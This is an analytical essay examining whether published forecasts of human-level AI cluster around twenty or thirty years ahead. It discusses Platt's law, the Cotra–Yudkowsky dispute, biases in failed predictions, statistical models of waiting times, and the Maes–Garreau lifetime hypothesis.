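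It is also closer to what a smooth curve would give. The lognormal curve used above puts 33% of predictions between 10 and 25 years, but its tail is too short for the edited database. Widening the curve until 22% of predictions lie beyond 75 years lowers the figure to 26%. Armstrong's percentages, overall and by professional group, are consistent with 21 of the 58 predictions falling in the band. The original curve would put 19 there and the widened curve 15. A surplus of two to six predictions could easily be chance.

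The two counts are only roughly comparable, because both the list and the coding changed. Armstrong plotted the "time to AI after", where "AI after" is AI Impacts' label for the minPY. His plot therefore uses the full length of deadlines that he may have halved in 2012. The flatter peak might come from these later dates, from AI Impacts' removal of repeat predictions, or from the extra five years in the band.

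Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse" but saw a "clear tendency" in most of the groups to predict AI 10 to 25 years ahead more often than at other dates. That range is popular, but a smooth, single-peaked distribution with a median of 30 years would also be densest there, so its popularity adds little evidence that forecasters are especially drawn to it.

### Ten to fifty years

Muehlhauser proposed a looser version of the saying, that people who have no idea when a technology will arrive may generally place it 10 to 50 years away. Ten years feels like the soonest reasonable answer when nobody can see a clear path to it. More than fifty feels overconfident unless the forecaster has a specific obstacle in mind.

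This describes a broad hump, which fits the predictions better than a spike at twenty years, but its breadth makes it harder to test. The lognormal curve puts 65% of predictions between 10 and 50 years without assuming anything about how people guess, so a large share in that range would not show that they were guessing.

The predictions may vary so widely partly because forecasters mean different things by human-level AI. Grace thinks the collected predictions are probably about different events. She also says that the supposed bias towards twenty years is one of the complaints about AI forecasts that seem weak to her.

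The 2012 count is the strongest evidence for that complaint. A smooth hump would put 17 to 21 predictions in the band, but the band holds 34. The surplus of 13 to 17 is about one in six or seven of the 95 predictions in the original database. In the edited database the surplus is at most about one in ten, and there may be none. Forecasters named twenty years somewhat more often than a smooth spread would predict, but 61 of the original 95 predictions lie outside the band.

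## Has the predicted distance stayed the same since the 1950s?

Testing the constant-distance claim means comparing predictions from different years. AI Impacts used its edited database to calculate the correlation between the year each prediction was made and its predicted time to AI, and to compare predictions made before 2000 with later ones. Both analyses used the minPY dates.

Neither method turned up a clear change, but the database has so few early predictions that both could have missed a large one.

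### A correlation of 0.13

AI Impacts found a correlation of 0.13 between the year in which a prediction was made and how many years ahead it put AI. Correlation measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line, on a scale from −1 to 1, so this one is positive but very weak. It would be negative if forecasters had never changed their predicted date, because the time to AI would have fallen by one year every year, and positive if that time had kept growing. The year of a prediction accounts for less than 2% of the variation in how far ahead it was.

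That is compatible with a constant distance, but a weak correlation can also occur alongside a steep trend if forecasters disagree enough. AI Impacts notes that most of the predictions were made within twenty years of one another. If the typical distance shrank by a year every year over that period, and forecasters' answers were spread like the lognormal curve used earlier to test for clustering, the correlation would be only about −0.15. With around 60 predictions, chance alone produces a correlation at least that far from zero about one time in four.

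Extreme dates can also distort the correlation. If AI Impacts included the prediction of the year 3012 in its calculation, that entry alone could have produced a correlation of roughly 0.1, even if the other predictions showed no trend. So the small positive correlation is not evidence that the predicted distance has grown.

### Before and after 2000

For the other comparison, AI Impacts plotted a cumulative curve for each group, showing what share of its members expected AI within ten years, within twenty, and so on. The largest gap between the curves was about 15 percentage points, which AI Impacts considers fairly likely to arise by chance. It says it picked 2000 as a natural cutoff, without conscious attention to the data.

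This method is less affected by outliers, and it can detect changes that don't move the average, such as a middle group splitting into optimists and pessimists. But it needs a lot of predictions. AI Impacts' counts by profession add up to 18 predictions from before 2000 and 41 since. Even if the underlying views were the same in both periods, samples of these sizes would produce curves that differ by 15 points or more about nine times in ten. Under a standard test, the gap would count as unusual only if it reached about 38 points.

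Even a halving of the typical distance might go undetected. If early forecasters typically said 40 years and later ones 20, with the same lognormal spread as before, their true curves would be at most about 33 points apart. The comparison can rule out a large change in opinion, but it could easily miss a moderate one.

The comparison is also largely between the 1990s and the years around 2010, a shorter span than the label "before 2000" suggests. AI Impacts has six predictions from before 1980, and Muehlhauser counted only three individual forecasts between 1971 and 1992. On those figures, at least half of the 18 early predictions date from 1993 to 1999. The 23 predictions from Alexander Kruel's interviews of 2011 and 2012 may make up most of the later ones.

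The saying fits the forecasts from that period quite well. The median predicted date was 2024 in the early group and 2042 in the later one, 18 years apart. The middle prediction in the early group was made in about 1993. If most of Kruel's interviewees are in the later group, its middle prediction was made in about 2011, also 18 years later. The expected date therefore receded by about one year per year, as Bostrom said. AI Impacts warns that the early median is noisy, and the two groups consist largely of different people, so the close match is partly luck.

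### The six earliest predictions

All six predictions from before 1980 put AI less than 30 years away, the median for the whole database. If early forecasters had held the same views as later ones, each prediction would have had an even chance of falling below the median, and the chance of all six doing so would be 1.6%. AI Impacts concludes that public predictions from this period were probably more optimistic than later ones. The coding doesn't explain the difference, because minPYs tend to make predictions look longer.

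The 1.6% is probably too low, though. It is correct only if the six predictions are independent, and two of them may be I. J. Good's, from 1959 and 1970. In that case there are only five people, and the chance doubles to about 3%. AI Impacts also says that it chose the 2000 cutoff in advance, but doesn't say so for 1980. If it chose 1980 after noticing a run of short predictions, the run would look more surprising than it was.

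If the early optimism is real, the predicted distance has grown, whereas the saying claims it stays the same. Suppose the typical forecast was 20 years in 1965 and 30 years in 2005. The expected date would then have moved 50 years later, from 1985 to 2035, in only 40 years.

But these six people may not represent what their colleagues thought. Muehlhauser found that the vast majority of early AI publications don't mention how soon human-level AI might come, and he thinks sceptics may have had less reason to write about it. Some critics rejected the whole idea, including the librarian Mortimer Taube, who argued in a 1961 book that machine intelligence was incompatible with Gödel's incompleteness theorem, a result about the limits of formal systems.

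Others were openly unsure. In 1960 the psychologist and computer scientist J. C. R. Licklider cited a study group's estimate that machines wouldn't do much militarily significant thinking on their own until 1980. He expected people and computers to work together in the meantime, perhaps for 15 years, but added that the 15 "may be 10 or 500". The computer scientists who answered Donald Michie's survey in 1972 were also more cautious than the six. By the 1990s, the people publishing dates may have changed, rather than researchers' beliefs.

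### Three forecasts in two decades

Muehlhauser counted three forecasts made between 1971 and 1992, two by the roboticist Hans Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz. Both estimated the computing power of the human brain and extended the trend in computer hardware until it reached that level. Three forecasts by one method can't show what people in the field generally expected.

The silence came when AI was attracting a great deal of money and publicity, in the early 1980s. Muehlhauser's explanation is that the excitement was about expert systems, programs that apply specialists' rules to a narrow job. One of them, R1, helped the Digital Equipment Corporation configure customers' orders and was saving it an estimated $40 million a year by 1986. Investors could believe in such products without expecting a machine to match a person at everything.

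Many researchers had also learned to avoid bold dates after the forecasts of the 1960s failed. At a 1984 panel, near the height of the boom, senior AI scientists warned that inflated expectations could end in disaster and introduced the term "AI winter". A 1982 *Fortune* article opened with the question of whether AI was on the threshold of a breakthrough, but according to the same article, AI still needed "many more years of work".

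Hardly anyone published a date for human-level AI in the 1970s and 1980s, so there is little basis for saying that it was predicted to be twenty years away throughout those decades. Public statements from about 1993 to 2012 support a roughly constant distance. Only a handful of forecasts date from before 1971, and they suggest a shorter distance.

### Where Platt's law came from

Some people say thirty years instead of twenty, and call the saying Platt's law after the science-fiction writer Charles Platt. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, stated it in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) as a rule that any AI forecast will put strong AI thirty years after the date of the forecast. He dates the rule to the 1980s and traces it through a 1993 speech by the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge.

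The published text of the speech doesn't quite contain this rule. Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, predicted greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, then noted Platt's point that AI enthusiasts "have been making claims like this for thirty years". Platt's thirty years refer to how long people had been making such claims. Vinge did recognize the problem of a date that keeps moving, because he gave fixed years to avoid "a relative-time ambiguity". He said he would be surprised if such intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

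One printed version of Vinge's speech, *The Coming Technological Singularity*, marks Platt's remark as a private communication, so Vinge gave readers no text to check the wording against. Platt may well have told people that forecasts always put human-level AI thirty years away, but if he did so in the 1980s, he had very few published forecasts to generalise from.

The law does not hold for every forecast. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, pointed out in *Biological Anchors* (2022) that Moravec in 1988 and the inventor Ray Kurzweil in 2001 both gave dates 22 years ahead. He did find exactly thirty years in Vinge's speech, but thought that Vinge might have chosen the number as a joke about Platt. Yudkowsky's own essay contains another exception. In 1999, as a teenager, he wrote that the most realistic date for a self-improving AI to take off was 2020.

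These exceptions depend on what each date refers to, as the table shows.

| Forecaster | Event | Date | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1988 | $10 million supercomputer matches the brain's computing power | 2010 | 22 |
| Moravec, 1988 | $1,000 personal computer does so | 2030 | 42 |
| Vinge, 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence, "thirty years" read as a deadline | 2023 | 30 |
| Vinge, 1993 | The same, midpoint of 2005 to 2030 | 2017 | 24 |
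| Yudkowsky, 1999 | Self-improving AI takes off | 2020 | 21 |
| Kurzweil, 2001 | $1,000 computer matches the brain's computing power | 2023 | 22 |

Moravec's case was the most contested. In the comments under Yudkowsky's essay, the AI researcher Paul Christiano objected that 2010 was Moravec's date for the hardware, and that Moravec seemed to expect the AI itself between 2010 and 2030. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo skimmed the book and found that Moravec expected machines to surpass people in every important way within fifty years. Kurzweil's 2023, as Yudkowsky quotes it, is also a date for hardware. So neither 22-year figure is clearly a counterexample to the law, although if Moravec's forecast was for 42 years, it doesn't fit the law either.

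### The dispute over Cotra's report

Yudkowsky brought up Platt's law to attack a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy. Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train an AI as capable as a human brain, and when someone could afford it. Her median date for AI with as much impact on the world as the Industrial Revolution was 2052, which was 32 years away. In his essay, an imaginary dialogue, Yudkowsky asks a character called OpenPhil whether its long and careful report happens to put AI about thirty years away.

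Yudkowsky suspected that the calculation had enough adjustable numbers to produce any date that sounded reasonable. When OpenPhil explains that it expects better algorithms to halve the computation required every two to three years, Yudkowsky's character remarks that he had been wondering which number let the report arrive at thirty years so exactly. OpenPhil's best defence is that the same method would also have given a date around 2050 in earlier years. If that is right, the method doesn't follow Platt's law, because its predicted date stays fixed and in 1990 it would have put AI sixty years away.

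Kokotajlo thought it mattered a lot whether the law was true. If forecasters typically said 10 years or 60, there would be less reason to suspect that a familiar number had influenced Cotra's choices. He posted AI Impacts' graph of the predictions, and another commenter, Matthew Barnett, drew the thirty-year line on it. Barnett judged the law "pretty much empirically validated", at least by the standards of a half-joking rule. Charlie Steiner replied that the data were only semi-decent from 1994 onwards. He thought the median since then was plausibly about 35 years, but noted that the kinds of people in the sample had changed over time.

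A median of 30 or 35 years is a much weaker finding than Platt's law, because the median can fall there even if hardly any forecasters predicted 30 years. In the original database, only seven or eight of the 95 predictions were for 26 to 30 years ahead.

In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021), Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, didn't think a real trendline would lie close to Barnett's either. He expected it to imply a distance of more than thirty years for Cotra's report. Barnett then fitted one and, as Alexander recounts, agreed that it didn't look great for the law. When he dropped every prediction for a date after 2100, a step he called arbitrary, the fit improved and the median came out at 25 years. But a cutoff by calendar year shortens the recent distances most. It would keep a 1960 forecast of 130 years, for example, but remove a 2010 forecast of 95 years.

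Karnofsky had a more basic objection. His own median, after taking the report into account, was 40 years, and he knew people who had used the same analysis to reach 15 years or less, so the analysis evidently didn't always lead to a forecast of thirty years. He conceded that the report's forecast fell in the same range of "a few decades" as many earlier ones, but he thought this did little to undermine it, because he considered the earlier forecasts fairly good. If AI arrives around 2060, as he expected, then Moravec was closer in 1988 than the many people who thought AI wasn't worth considering. This argument depends on Karnofsky's own date, which was part of what Yudkowsky disputed, but it does show that resembling past forecasts counts against a new one only if the past ones were bad.

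Another commenter thought that Platt's law hardly mattered to the essay, and this seems right. Yudkowsky mainly argued that the brain's use of computation is weak evidence of how much an AI will need, and that argument would hold even if nobody had ever predicted that AI was thirty years away.

The adjustable number he had joked about, the rate of algorithmic progress, was Cotra's largest error, according to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Alexander, 2026). Her main source had found that the computation needed for an image-recognition task halved about every 16 months. She lengthened this to two to three years, partly because she expected slower progress on general abilities than on a narrow benchmark, and she said she had researched this part of the model least. Later estimates put the improvement at about 200% a year, against roughly 30% in her model. Her choice made the predicted date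 later, but that doesn't show that she was aiming for thirty years.

### Since 2020

The predicted distance has shrunk since Cotra's report. By 2022 she had moved her date to 2040, which was 18 years away instead of 32. Alexander also describes an updated version of her model that Tom Davidson published in 2023, with a median of 2043, or 20 years away. In 2025 John Crox reran Davidson's model with newer figures for computing power and algorithms and got 2030, five years away.

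These forecasts all come from one model, so they are more like one changing opinion than several independent ones. However, Alexander reports a wider shift, with most discussion in 2026 centered on dates ranging from the late 2020s to the 2040s. Under Platt's law, a forecaster in 2025 should have predicted 2055.

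## What failed predictions and a constant distance can show

Armstrong and Sotala used the predictions that had already failed to argue that recent ones are probably no better. A related argument is that forecasters who keep saying "twenty years" as the decades pass can't be responding to evidence. Both arguments rely on predicted dates as evidence of how people reason, but good and bad reasoning can lead to the same dates.

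### Fifteen failures

By 2012, the dates that Armstrong had assigned to 15 of the 95 predictions had passed without human-level AI. Most of the 15 were from before the "AI winter", the slump that followed the boom of the early 1980s. When Armstrong and Sotala plotted how far ahead these predictions had put AI, they saw an "uncanny similarity" to their graphs for experts and non-experts, which together cover all 95. Their argument has four steps:

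1. Fifteen predictions have failed.
2. Those 15 put AI about as far ahead as the whole set does.
3. Forecasters who give the same distances are probably reasoning in the same way.
4. Recent predictions therefore probably share the errors of the failed ones.

They don't state the third step, but their conclusion, which they cautiously call "not unlikely", depends on it. In *AI timeline predictions*, Armstrong went further, calling it "extraordinarily unlikely" that well-informed, unbiased experts would arrive at exactly the same spread of dates as their biased and incorrect predecessors. He allowed that modern forecasters might know more, or that AI might be close this time. But he thought bias was the more likely explanation, because forecasters improve when they soon find out whether they were right, and people predicting human-level AI don't get that feedback.

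The 15 predictions all failed because human-level AI had not arrived by 2012, so they are weaker evidence of poor judgement than 15 independent failures would be. A forecast can also miss its date without being mistaken. Someone who gave AI an even chance of arriving by 1995 also gave it an even chance of arriving later or never.

The third step is doubtful because people can arrive at the same distance by different methods. Armstrong and Sotala themselves contrast forecasters who built models, such as Kurzweil and Waltz, with others who went by feeling, including Good in 1962 and Armstrong in 2007. The same distance can also be wrong in one decade and right in another. A forecast of "twenty years" was wrong in 1960, but in 2010 it meant 2030, which is within the range of dates that *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* gives for current discussion.

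### Short predictions fail first

AI Impacts objects to comparing failed predictions with the whole set. The predictions that have failed by any given time are disproportionately those made early and those with short timelines, so they don't represent what people have been predicting.

Suppose that in 1980, 1990, 2000 and 2010, equal numbers of people predict that human-level AI will arrive in 10, 20 and 30 years, so forecasting habits stay the same. The table shows which predictions have failed by the end of 2010 if it hasn't arrived by then.

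| Year of prediction | 10 years ahead | 20 years ahead | 30 years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 1990, failed | 2000, failed | 2010, failed |
| 1990 | 2000, failed | 2010, failed | 2020, open |
| 2000 | 2010, failed | 2020, open | 2030, open |
| 2010 | 2020, open | 2030, open | 2040, open |

Three of the failed predictions were for 10 years, two were for 20 and one was for 30. Their mean is 16.7 years, compared with 20 for all twelve predictions and 23.3 for the six that are still open. Someone who looked only at the failures would think forecasters used to be more optimistic, although every group made the same predictions.

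Statisticians call this problem right truncation, and it is familiar from epidemics. *Estimating a time-to-event distribution from right-truncated data in an epidemic* gives the example of a sample of COVID-19 patients who had died by 5 April 2020. Patients whose symptoms began on 20 March could be in the sample only if they died in under 16 days, and those whose symptoms began on 31 March only if they died in under five. The sample therefore makes the time from symptoms to death look shorter than it is. The error can be large. *Using statistics and mathematical modelling to understand infectious disease outbreaks* estimates an average incubation period from 65 early Wuhan cases of 3.49 days without a correction for truncation and 4.69 days with one.

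In the example, then, unchanged habits produce failures that don't match the total. The two match only if habits changed. The predictions from 1980 to 2000 already include three of each length, so to give the total the same proportions as the failures, the forecasters of 2010 would have to add six 10-year predictions, three 20-year ones and no 30-year ones. Their mean would be 13.3 years, while every earlier group's was 20.

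AI Impacts draws the same conclusion about the real predictions. If the failed predictions resemble the full set, later forecasters must have made fewer long-range predictions than earlier ones. If the old forecasts were bad, that would seem to be good news about the recent ones.

### How much this matters for the real data

The bias would be small if predictions were short compared with the time between groups of forecasters. If the groups in the example were a century apart, every early prediction would reach its predicted date before the next group made theirs. In the database, AI Impacts puts both the length of predictions and the time between groups at around twenty years, so the bias matters. If predictions followed the lognormal curve used earlier to test for clustering, with a median of 30 years, about 70% of those from 1965 would have failed by 2012, but only 24% of those from 1995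 and 3% of those from 2005.

Armstrong considered part of this problem. He noticed that the failures included no very long predictions, but said this wasn't because such predictions needed more time to fail. According to him, nobody in the database had put AI more than fifty years away before the 1990s. That is partly because he entered Michie's 1972 survey as a single median. If he had entered the answers separately, the database would have included the 42% that put AI more than fifty years away. Those predictions could not yet have failed in 2012, since their dates were later than 2022.

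Fifteen predictions are also too few to judge a match by eye. About 36% of the full 95 put AI 16 to 25 years ahead. In a random sample of 15 from a large population with that share, two to nine predictions would fall in that range about 97% of the time. Groups with quite different habits could therefore produce similar graphs.

A better test compares all the early predictions with all the later ones, whether or not they have failed. AI Impacts did this for predictions made before and after 2000 and found no clear difference. The early group's median date was 2024, so at least half of its predictions had not yet failed in 2012, and a graph of failures would have left them out.

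Based on this comparison, AI Impacts accepts a weaker version of the 2012 conclusion: if the earlier methods were unsuccessful, the similarity is some evidence against current ones. The six predictions from before 1980 don't fit that conclusion. All six had failed by 2009, but they were more optimistic than the later ones, so in this small sample modern forecasters least resemble the group with the clearest record of failure.

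### A wait that never gets shorter

A constant distance to the predicted date may suggest that forecasts aren't based on information about the world, because the world has changed a great deal since the 1950s and such forecasts should have changed too. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) calls the similarity of old and new predictions only "weak evidence" that the new ones aren't strongly affected by evidence. One reason for caution is that a reasonable forecaster can give the same distance for decades.

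The simplest case is an event that has the same chance of happening every year. For example, an atom of radioactive promethium-145 has an even chance of decaying within 17.7 years, its half-life. If it hasn't decayed by then, the even-odds date is another 17.7 years away. Mathematicians call such a wait *memoryless*.

If the event happens at a constant rate *r* per year, the chance that it hasn't happened after *t* years is *e* to the power of −*rt*. This chance falls to one half after ln 2 divided by *r* years, or about 0.693/*r*, which is called the half-life. A rate of 2.3% a year gives a half-life of about 30 years.

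The chance of waiting another *t* years after *s* years have passed is *e* to the power of −*r*(*s* + *t*) divided by *e* to the power of −*rs*. This equals *e* to the power of −*rt*, the same as at the start, so the years already waited make no difference. A forecaster who believed this about AI and expected a 30-year wait would have said 1990 in 1960 and 2020 in 1990. The expected date would have moved back one year every year, even though the forecaster had made no mistake in reasoning.

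A constant chance is most plausible if AI depends on an idea that someone might have at any time. Armstrong and Sotala distinguish this kind of "insight" from "grind", which is progress through hard work and money. They point out that mathematicians seldom try to predict when someone will solve a major problem. If AI needs only grind, the distance should shrink as people do the work.

### A wait that gets longer

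Nobody knows the yearly chance that human-level AI will arrive, and this uncertainty makes the expected wait grow as years pass without it. Suppose a forecaster thinks AI is equally likely to be easy, with a 10% chance of arriving each year, or hard, with a 1% chance. The forecaster would then give AI even odds of arriving within about 17 years. The chance of going twenty years without AI is 12% if it is easy and 82% if it is hard. If that happens, the forecaster should lower the probability that AI is easy from 50% to 13%, and would then give it even odds of arriving within about another 55 years.

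The statistician Frank Proschan proved in 1963 that mixing different constant rates in this way always produces a rate that falls over time. *A new lifetime model with decreasing failure rate* (2010) uses this result to show that the average remaining wait grows in a model of this kind.

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, applies the same idea to AI. He asks what someone should expect if they had gone into isolation in 1956, when the field began, and had heard only how much effort had gone into AI and that nobody had succeeded yet.

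In Davidson's simplest version, every year has the same unknown chance of success. After *n* years of failure, the estimated chance for the next year is 1/(*N* + *n*/*v*), where 1/*N* is the estimate for the first year and a larger *v* makes the estimate fall more slowly. With his central value of *N* = 300, and *v* = 1, the estimate falls from 1 in 300 in 1956 to 1 in 364 after 64 years of failure. The wait until success is as likely as not is *N* + *n* − 1 years, so it grows from 299 years to 363. The predicted date moves from 2255 to 2383, or two years later for every year that passes.

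*A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) gives a formula for forecasters who start with almost no opinion about the rate. After *T* years without success, the chance of no success in the next *t* years is 1/(1 + *t*/*T*). This is one half when *t* equals *T*, so the median remaining wait is always as long as the wait so far. The table compares the three approaches, counting from 1956.

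| Year of forecast | Known constant chance, 30-year half-life | Sevilla and Erdil's rule | Davidson's rule, *N* = 300 and *v* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1966 | 30 years (1996) | 10 years (1976) | 309 years (2275) |
| 1986 | 30 years (2016) | 30 years (2016) | 329 years (2315) |
| 2006 | 30 years (2036) | 50 years (2056) | 349 years (2355) |

In the last two columns, the expected wait grows by a year for each year without AI. The columns differ by 299 years only because the forecaster's starting beliefs differ. Sevilla and Erdil warn that their rule works poorly when people have good reason to expect a long wait but haven't been waiting long. Ambitious research projects typically take a long time, so the rule is little excuse for someone who predicted in 1966 that AI would arrive within ten years.

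Fusion power seems to have followed the same pattern. Turchi (2022), in *Fusion power's future*, recalls from sixty years in the field that a reactor was 10 years away when the research was 10 years old, 20 years away after 20 years, and 30 years away after 30. He suggests that optimism can shape predictions more than hard facts do while a technology is still exploratory, though the dates would also fit careful updating by forecasters. He also remembers people making the thirty-year joke about electric rocket propulsion, which hundreds of spacecraft now use.

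### What forecasters learned in the meantime

These models justify a constant or growing distance only if forecasters learned nothing relevant except that AI hadn't arrived. Davidson says one weakness of his own approach is that it leaves out evidence about how close AI is, which some people consider the most important evidence available.

Between 1960 and 2010, forecasters saw early AI programs disappoint, computers become enormously faster, and a machine beat the world chess champion. A constant distance doesn't prove that they ignored these events. The disappointments were a reason to predict a later date and the faster computers were a reason to predict an earlier one, so the effects might have cancelled out. But a defender of the forecasters would have to show that they weighed both, since anyone can claim afterwards that the evidence was balanced.

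Forecasters who gave a specific reason for their date are harder to excuse. For example, hardware-based forecasts like those of Moravec and Waltz should get one year closer every year, as long as computing power keeps to its trend. Someone who used this method and still said "twenty years" a decade later would need to explain what had changed, such as a higher estimate of the brain's computing power.

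Davidson's results show how much such information can matter. When he treats each calendar year as one attempt at building AI, his central estimate of the chance of success by 2036 is 4%. When he counts attempts by the growth in computing power instead, the estimate rises to 15%, because he expected computing power to grow quickly.

### How to tell bias from uncertainty

Asking forecasters for probabilities at several dates can help show why they say "twenty years". Someone who says it because they believe in a constant yearly chance should give human-level AI about a 29% chance of arriving within ten years and a 25% chance of taking more than forty. A forecaster who gives the same answer but is nearly certain that AI will arrive within thirty years should predict shorter waits as time passes.

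*What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports probabilities of this kind from a 2022 forecasting tournament. About thirty superforecasters, people with strong records in earlier forecasting contests, estimated when Nick Bostrom would affirm that artificial general intelligence exists. They gave a 1% chance by 2030, 20.5% by 2050 and 74.8% by 2100. If the yearly chance were constant, 20.5% by 2050 would imply about 6% by 2030 and 47% by 2100, so these forecasters expected the yearly chance to rise.

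Their figures therefore imply that the distance should shrink. If the yearly chance is steady between 2050 and 2100, the even-odds date is about 2070, 48 years after the tournament. If AI has not arrived by 2050 and the yearly chance stays the same, the even-odds date will be about 2080, which will then be 30 years away. A group that had learned nothing else but still said "48 years" in 2050 would contradict its earlier forecast.

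Another way to tell whether forecasters update is to follow the same person over time. If one person says "twenty years" in 1965 and another says it in 2005, neither has failed to update. This is a problem for the database because the three groups Muehlhauser identified consist largely of different people. Repeating a survey doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Grace asked researchers the same questions in 2016 and 2022, but Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reports that most of the experts in the second survey were new.

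Good is one of the few early forecasters whose revisions are on record. Excluding his open-ended forecast from 1965, his dates were 20 years away in 1959, 16 in 1962 and 24 in 1970. The first two forecasts gave almost the same calendar year, 1979 and then 1978. Over the eight years from 1962 to 1970, the distance grew by eight years, which is the rate that both Davidson's rule and Sevilla and Erdil's give. He may have been updating sensibly, or he may have kept postponing a date he was attached to.

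A forecast that moves earlier is easier to interpret. In 2020 Cotra's date was 2052, and by 2022 she had moved it to 2040. Neither a habit of predicting AI the same number of years away nor a long wait without AI can explain this, because both would have made her date later. She must have been responding to something else, though the change alone doesn't show that she was right to move it.

Forecasters can also get feedback sooner by predicting milestones on the way to human-level AI. Armstrong and Sotala recommend checking such partial predictions. Readers of *AI timeline predictions* asked whether anyone had compared people's AI forecasts with their record of predicting progress in chess, backgammon or the quiz show *Jeopardy!* Simon's forecast of a computer chess champion within ten years had failed by 1968, more than a decade before his deadline for machines that could do any work a man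 can do.

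## Do people predict AI within their own lifetimes?

The Maes–Garreau law began with a talk about mind uploading, the idea of copying a person's mind into a computer so that it outlives the body. Pattie Maes, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, noticed that several of her colleagues expected this to become possible fairly soon. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, her former postdoctoral supervisor, writes in *Flesh and Machines* that she found as many people as she could who had publicly predicted uploading, and compared their dates with the years in which they would turn seventy (reprinted in Futility Closet, *Lifeboats for All*, 2013). He reports that the years matched for every one of them. According to Brooks, she gave the talk, "Why Immortality Is a Dead Idea", in 1993 at Ars Electronica, a technology and art festival in Linz, Austria.

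Maes did not write up the talk or keep the data, so nobody can check how many people she compared or how close the matches were. The festival's programme for that year lists a different talk, *Building Artificial Creatures* (Maes, 1993). It is about simulated animals that respond to a user's gestures, with nothing on immortality. She may have given two talks or changed her subject.

Even a perfect match could arise without any wish to survive. Suppose all her colleagues were born around 1950 and all expected uploading around 2020 because of trends in computing. Each would have named a year close to their seventieth birthday without considering their own death. Distinguishing a wish to survive from a shared opinion about the date requires predictions from people of different ages.

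### Kelly's chart

Kevin Kelly named the law in a 2007 blog essay, *The Maes-Garreau Point* (The Technium). He also drew on the journalist Joel Garreau, who had suggested that people tend to expect any technology that seems achievable to arrive within their own lifetimes. Kelly defined the Maes-Garreau point as the latest date at which a prediction can come true while the person who made it is still alive. His law is that "most favorable predictions about future technology" fall on or before that date.

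Kelly and a researcher collected predictions of the Singularity, the moment when a machine smarter than any human makes the future impossible to imagine, along with the predictors' birthdates. In about half the cases, the Singularity was due within the predictor's lifetime, assuming the predictor lived to 100. Assuming a more typical lifespan would have lowered that share or left it unchanged.

The chart's dates are also doubtful. One online commenter, who knew the work of several people on the chart, called the data "just terrible quality". According to this commenter, the chart listed 2004, three years before Kelly's essay, as Nick Bostrom's date for the Singularity, although Bostrom had spread his probability across the whole century and beyond. It gave the low end of a range for Eliezer Yudkowsky, and 2070 for Marvin Minsky, who had also said "5 to 500" years. It left out Turing and Good,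 along with several well-known people who expected superintelligent machines long after their own deaths but didn't use the word "Singularity".

Some of these mistakes matter less than others. Yudkowsky was a teenager in 1999 and about forty in 2020, so he would have been fairly young at either end of a range from 2005 to 2020. Correcting his entry would leave him among those who expected to see the Singularity, but not among those who expected it just before they died.

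Kelly's second explanation, which does not involve hope, is that people find it hard to picture the world after their own death, so they imagine a future they could live to see. If this is right, predictions of feared technologies should follow the same pattern as predictions of welcome ones. Kelly acknowledged not having checked many predictions about other technologies.

### Just before death, or some time before it

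Kelly's story about Maes's colleagues illustrates the strong form of the law, but he worded the law in its weak form, which allows any date before the forecaster's death. The table shows what each form implies for people who expect to live to 80, alongside forecasters who say "twenty years" whatever their age.

| Age of predictor | Strong form | Weak form | Constant distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 50 years | 50 years or less | 20 years |
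| 40 | 40 years | 40 years or less | 20 years |
| 50 | 30 years | 30 years or less | 20 years |
| 60 | 20 years | 20 years or less | 20 years |

Under the strong form of the claim, each extra year of age takes a year off the predicted time to AI, so the correlation between them is −1. If forecasters vary around twenty years for reasons unrelated to age, the correlation is zero. A 60-year-old who says "twenty years" fits either pattern, so distinguishing the two requires predictions from younger forecasters.

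The weak form is harder to test because everyone in the constant-distance column satisfies it too. It does imply that older people would give shorter forecasts if people's answers span all their remaining years. If people of these four ages each chose a date at random from their remaining years, their answers would average 25, 20, 15 and 10 years, and the correlation with age would be about −0.47.

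Forecasters who wanted to be retired before anyone could check their predictions would also produce a correlation of −1, so a test by age covers this safety motive too.

### Inside or outside the lifetime

When Armstrong first wrote about the database in August 2012, he thought it didn't include the predictors' ages. He guessed that most predictors had named a date within their own lifetimes. The ages were in a file he hadn't looked at, and Sotala used them to check his guess.

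Sotala assumed that everyone would live to 80 and checked whether each predicted date came before or after the predictor reached that age. Of the 65 predictions he could classify, 31 fell within the predictor's lifetime and 34 fell after it. When he kept only each person's earliest prediction, 19 of the remaining 46 fell within the lifetime and 27 fell after it. Neither count supports the claim that most people predict AI within their own lifetimes.

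The second count appears to support the law less partly because Sotala dropped 19 repeat predictions. Of these, 12 put AI within the forecaster's lifetime and 7 put it outside, so people who forecast often were more likely than others to expect to live to see AI.

His rule for including predictions also favoured late dates. If he didn't know someone's age, he could count their prediction only if it was so distant that they would obviously be dead by then, so it always counted as "outside". For his next calculation he needed a specific year of death, which left only 37 of the 46, presumably those with recorded ages. They split almost evenly, with 18 dates at or before the expected death and 19 after it.

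### How close to the death date

A reader pointed out that the law is mainly about predictions that fall close to the end of the predictor's life, so Sotala subtracted each person's expected year of death from the predicted year of AI. Someone who predicted that AI would arrive 20 years before their expected death scored −20.

He assumed that people would live to 80, but some had made predictions after that age, so he set their life expectancy to their age at the time. An 85-year-old, for example, was assumed to die at 85. He called this "somewhat ugly", and it means that nobody over 80 could score below zero. Eighty is also too low for people in their seventies, who have already survived the risks that bring the average down. Using a life table to estimate lifespan at each age would have been better.

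| Predicted date of AI | Number of predictors |
|---|---|
| More than 20 years before expected death | 6 |
| 11 to 20 years before | 3 |
| 6 to 10 years before | 6 |
| Within 5 years either way | 6 |
| 6 to 10 years after | 2 |
| 11 to 20 years after | 4 |
| More than 20 years after | 10 |

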